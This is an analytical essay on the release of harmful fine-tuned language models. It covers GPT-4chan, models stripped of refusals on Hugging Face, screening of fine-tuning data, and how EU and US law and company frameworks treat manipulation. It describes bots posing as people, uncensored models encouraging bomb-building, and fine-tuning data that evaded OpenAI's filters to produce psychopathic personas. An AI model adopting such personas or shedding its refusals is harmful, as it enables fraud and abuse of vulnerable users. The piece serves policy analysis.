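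Tran's point also raises the question of who else was responsible. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, notes that other people had supplied the base model, the dataset and the website, all openly and for respectable reasons. Vee also doubts that there is an "AI community" able to set rules for everyone who can now train a model. The signatories mostly worked at universities and technology companies, while Kilcher worked on the project outside any institution and needed no ethics board's approval. An ethics board might not have prevented the deception, since the University of Zurich's committee approved the later Reddit experiment, in which bots also posed as people.

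### "Zero instances of actual harm"

Kilcher called the project a prank. In Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), he complained that his critics talked vaguely about harm but had "absolutely zero instances of actual harm". On Hugging Face, he challenged them to name a harm that GPT-4chan made possible but GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not.

His reply combines two arguments. One is that no harm happened, and the other is that any harm would have been possible without him.

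The first argument is weak because nobody could tell whether the posts did harm. The board is anonymous, and no one surveyed its readers before and after. Kilcher may well be right that 30,000 more hateful posts made little difference to the average user of /pol/, who was there for such posts. But we can't infer from this what 1,400 downloaders might do with the model on a forum for teenagers or for a minority group. Os Keyes, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was foreseeable and that demanding proof of it missed the point. People usually judge reckless acts by the harm that was likely, even if none occurred.

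Kilcher's better argument was that it was hard to make GPT-4chan say anything specific, so it would be poor at running a campaign against a chosen person. Cramer's own test fits this. Given four harmless tweets, the model responded to one with a racial slur and turned another, about climate change, into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. A model like that can flood a forum with abuse, but it would be very bad at gaining a person's trust in order to deceive them.

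The research benefit was modest. GPT-4chan slightly outperformed GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Kilcher announced that training on 4chan had made it more truthful. The Gradient points out that all the models in the comparison did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so a model can improve its score just by losing learned information and answering more randomly. Vee gives Kilcher more credit, since a test that ranks a hate-forum model above the others clearly has a problem. But Kilcher could have shown this by publishing the scores and giving the weights to researchers who asked.

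### Publish, withhold or leave unbuilt

The case for open publication is that it improves detection and lets others scrutinize the work. PersonaHate's synthetic monologues improved detection of hate speech written by real people, and other teams can build on such work only if they can see how it was done. Openness also helps independent researchers, who may lack the affiliation a gatekeeper looks for. Secrecy offers little protection when the method is to collect text and continue training a model on it.

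A middle course is to publish the method but restrict the weights or the data. The Gradient lists four earlier projects that used generative models to produce hate speech for research, none of which released a model trained to generate it. One of them, ToxiGen, asked people who wanted its dataset to state their intentions on a form, and argued that the benefit to content moderation outweighed the risk. This approach preserves most of the scientific value, because reviewers can check the argument and serious laboratories can apply for the restricted material. A form won't stop a determined liar, but it creates a record and deters people who are merely curious. Restricting access is also less effective if the raw material stays public, as the /pol/ dataset did.

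There is a good case for not building such a model at all, because a less dangerous tool will often suffice. PersonaHate prompted ordinary models instead of fine-tuning a bigoted one. A classifier trained on human-labelled offensive posts detected predators as well as one trained on Dexter's sentences. If a prompted model can supply the examples, fine-tuning a model to have a permanent harmful persona adds risk for little benefit. This argument doesn't apply to safety researchers who study how fine-tuning produces a dark persona, since they need the fine-tuned model itself, but they can usually keep it in the laboratory.

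The best default is probably to publish methods and test results freely, and to give out weights on application. Whether to release data should be decided case by case. A set of ten thousand insults adds almost nothing to what is already online. The same number of conversations that successfully persuaded lonely people to send money would be far more useful, both to a bank's fraud team and to a fraudster, so they deserve tighter control than GPT-4chan did. A rule based on how offensive the text looks would wrongly restrict the insults more than the conversations.

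### How much risk a release adds

Kilcher's second argument, that other tools could do the same harm, is the more serious one. A release should be judged by how much it adds to the harm people can already do with other tools, and much of the evidence suggests that it adds little. A short prompt brought Llama close to the maximum score on questionnaires about dark traits. Scam workers already use ordinary ChatGPT, and no experiment has shown that a model fine-tuned into a dark persona manipulates people better than a prompted one.

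Releasing a model can add risk even if others could already have trained a similar one. GPT-4chan took about three months to develop, but downloading it took minutes. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 1,400 people who downloaded it wanted to flood a forum with abuse but would never have trained a model themselves. Those one or two people could still post a lot of abuse, since Kilcher's bots produced 30,000 posts in two days.

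When somebody prompts a hosted model to play a villain, the company can refuse the request, notice a pattern of abuse, close the account, or correct a weakness for all its users at once. Someone who downloads fine-tuned weights has a lasting persona and no company watching how it is used. The villain models in the SaRFT study also refused far fewer harmful requests, so one download may supply both a nasty character and a more compliant assistant. If later research shows that a certain kind of persona is dangerous, nobody can recall the copies.

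Each release changes the baseline for judging the next one, which looks less important because a similar model is already available. A hundred developers could each say truthfully that their own model added almost nothing, even though together they had made such models ordinary. Such models have largely become ordinary since 2022, so Kilcher's argument would be more convincing for a new 4chan model today than it was for his.

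### Models with the refusals removed

The larger supply now consists of open models that someone has altered to remove their trained tendency to refuse. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on a home computer.

Other counts use different definitions but also show rapid growth. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the site, and found that the number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

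Automation has sped up the production of uncensored models. According to 10a Labs, people produced about 89 original ones per month until late 2025, when a tool that automates most of the process appeared, and about 338 per month afterwards. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, but people used the tool to make more than half of the new models in early 2026.

Removing a model is much less effective once it has been copied. The people who strip out refusals and the people who repackage the results are mostly different, and they use separate accounts, file formats and websites, so deleting the original leaves the copies in place. Platforms could slow the spread of new models by acting against a few busy accounts, because three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, though any copies already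 downloaded remain.

An uncensored model has lost the habit of refusing but may otherwise sound like any cheerful assistant, so it is different from a model with a dark persona. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that he was disturbed by the "bubbly persona" with which some of these models encouraged a user to build a bomb. For manipulation, a cheerful model that doesn't refuse is more worrying than one that imitates 4chan. A romance fraudster needs a model that is pleasant, patient and willing to help with fraud, and a policy aimed at models that sound like psychopaths would not cover it.

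10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on these models on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, since they could serve good or bad purposes. Security researchers want models that will discuss attacks, and police may want one that can simulate a terrorist plot. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told NPR that he objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask, and fears that unrestricted models will otherwise belong only to the powerful. His worry about concentrated power is reasonable, but it supports public access to capable models more clearly than to models tuned for abuse.

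Developers have since openly released successors to GPT-4chan. *GPT4chan Series Release*, by v2ray, offers two models trained on 4chan posts, with 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their training data excludes /pol/, and v2ray recommends using them only for research and checking their output before posting it. SicariusSicariiStuff credits 4chan data for some of the qualities of *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026), promises harsh "roasting" of the user, and rates the model 9.5 out of 10 for lack of censorship. Another account has re-uploaded a copy to Hugging Face. Blocking the original GPT-4chan thus stopped the distribution of one set of files on one website, and did not establish a general rule against such models.

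Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes the same difficulty in *Hugging Face*, which notes that the company says it removes models that break its policies, but that users have reportedly uploaded models capable of producing harmful material. In some fields, training a model without the dangerous knowledge is a more durable safeguard, and early research on biological weapons is encouraging. This approach is much less promising for manipulation, because a model learns how people deceive one another from novels, news and ordinary conversation, and without that knowledge it would understand very little about people.

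### Vetting the training data

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights and can inspect what customers submit. In this way, OpenAI's usage policies kept out 20 of the 64 psychopathy statements when Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned its models.

The remaining 44 statements were still available, as were all 36 statements about Machiavellianism, which on average raised psychopathy scores more than the psychopathy statements did. Someone could therefore still produce a similar persona using another questionnaire, even though the check had removed the most objectionable sentences from one.

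It is harder to say how much excluding the 20 statements achieved. The Gemini and Llama models received the full psychopathy questionnaire, so comparing them with the four OpenAI models would be a useful start, but the main results average all seven models. Even a clear difference between the two groups could come from the base models rather than the missing statements, so the best test would be to fine-tune the same model with and without those statements.

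Other policies would face the same difficulty. "It is wise to flatter important people" is an ordinary statement from a psychological test, and agreeing with it breaks no sensible rule. The persona comes from dozens of such answers that all express the same trait. A reviewer who checks each line separately will miss the pattern, just as a moderation tool that reads one message at a time misses a romance scam. Stricter screening of individual lines would mainly inconvenience psychologists and fraud researchers, whose data contains the same statements.

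Testing the finished model would work better. Before letting the customer use it, the provider could give it dilemmas and long conversations and compare its answers with the original model's. The provider could also monitor internal warning signs such as the "toxic persona" feature, though a model that manipulates people through warmth might not trigger it. Approved researchers could receive an exemption for a model that fails. None of this is available for an open model, because only the person fine-tuning it is in a position to run the checks.

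### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5 forbids marketing or using an AI system that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It separately forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

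The ban's wording suits manipulative personas better than callous ones. It clearly covers a system that persuades lonely pensioners to hand over their savings, even if its tone is friendly. A chatbot that merely insults people probably falls outside the ban unless the insults distort their decisions. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from this one. It does exempt systems built solely for scientific research, which should protect a laboratory that studies a callous or manipulative persona without offering it to the public.

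It is less clear whether the Act covers someone who only uploads weights. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which includes further parts such as a user interface, and Article 5 applies to systems. It therefore covers whoever turns the weights into a manipulative chatbot, but may not cover the person who supplied them.

The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. The code is voluntary, and Meta, which makes the Llama models, declined to sign it that month. Its manipulation category focuses on large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions rather than on ordinary romance scams.

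The code is very unlikely to apply to a hobbyist. The European Commission's guidelines suggest treating someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and the computing power needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so someone retraining all its weights would have to process about 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Dexter's fine-tuning processed at most about 41 million, less than a hundred-thousandth of that number.

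New York and California were among the first US states to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is not human where a reasonable person might be misled. It also adds protections for children and lets injured users sue. It exempts video-game characters that discuss only the game and avoid certain sensitive subjects, which helps designers of fictional villains.

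Both laws apply to whoever offers the companion to users, including someone who has built it on a fine-tuned open model. Neither bans manipulation in general, so a companion could disclose that it is software, handle talk of suicide properly and still make a user feel guilty for saying goodbye.

### What the companies' frameworks cover

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have moved in opposite directions on manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that should trigger extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe, large-scale harm. In its first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion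 from that list, leaving OpenAI to address it through usage policies, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI's approach makes some sense if the danger lies mainly in how people use a model, because people can commit fraud even with a mediocre one. But usage policies and investigations work only while the company hosts the model. OpenAI can use them to stop a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through its service, but they offer little protection once someone has downloaded an open model.

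| Rule | Fine-tuning in private | Uploading the weights | Offering a public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Not unless used on people | Unclear | Yes, if it manipulates people and significant harm is likely |
| AI Act code of practice | No | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| New York and California companion laws | No | Probably not | Yes, if it acts as a companion to users there |
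| Google DeepMind and OpenAI frameworks | No | No | No, if built on another developer's open model |

Fraud, threats and harassment remain crimes whatever software the offender uses, but those laws generally apply after someone has acted.

Before releasing an open model, a company can fine-tune it maliciously to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI did this for biology and cybersecurity before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It did not report a similar test for manipulation, which was no longer on its list of tracked risks.
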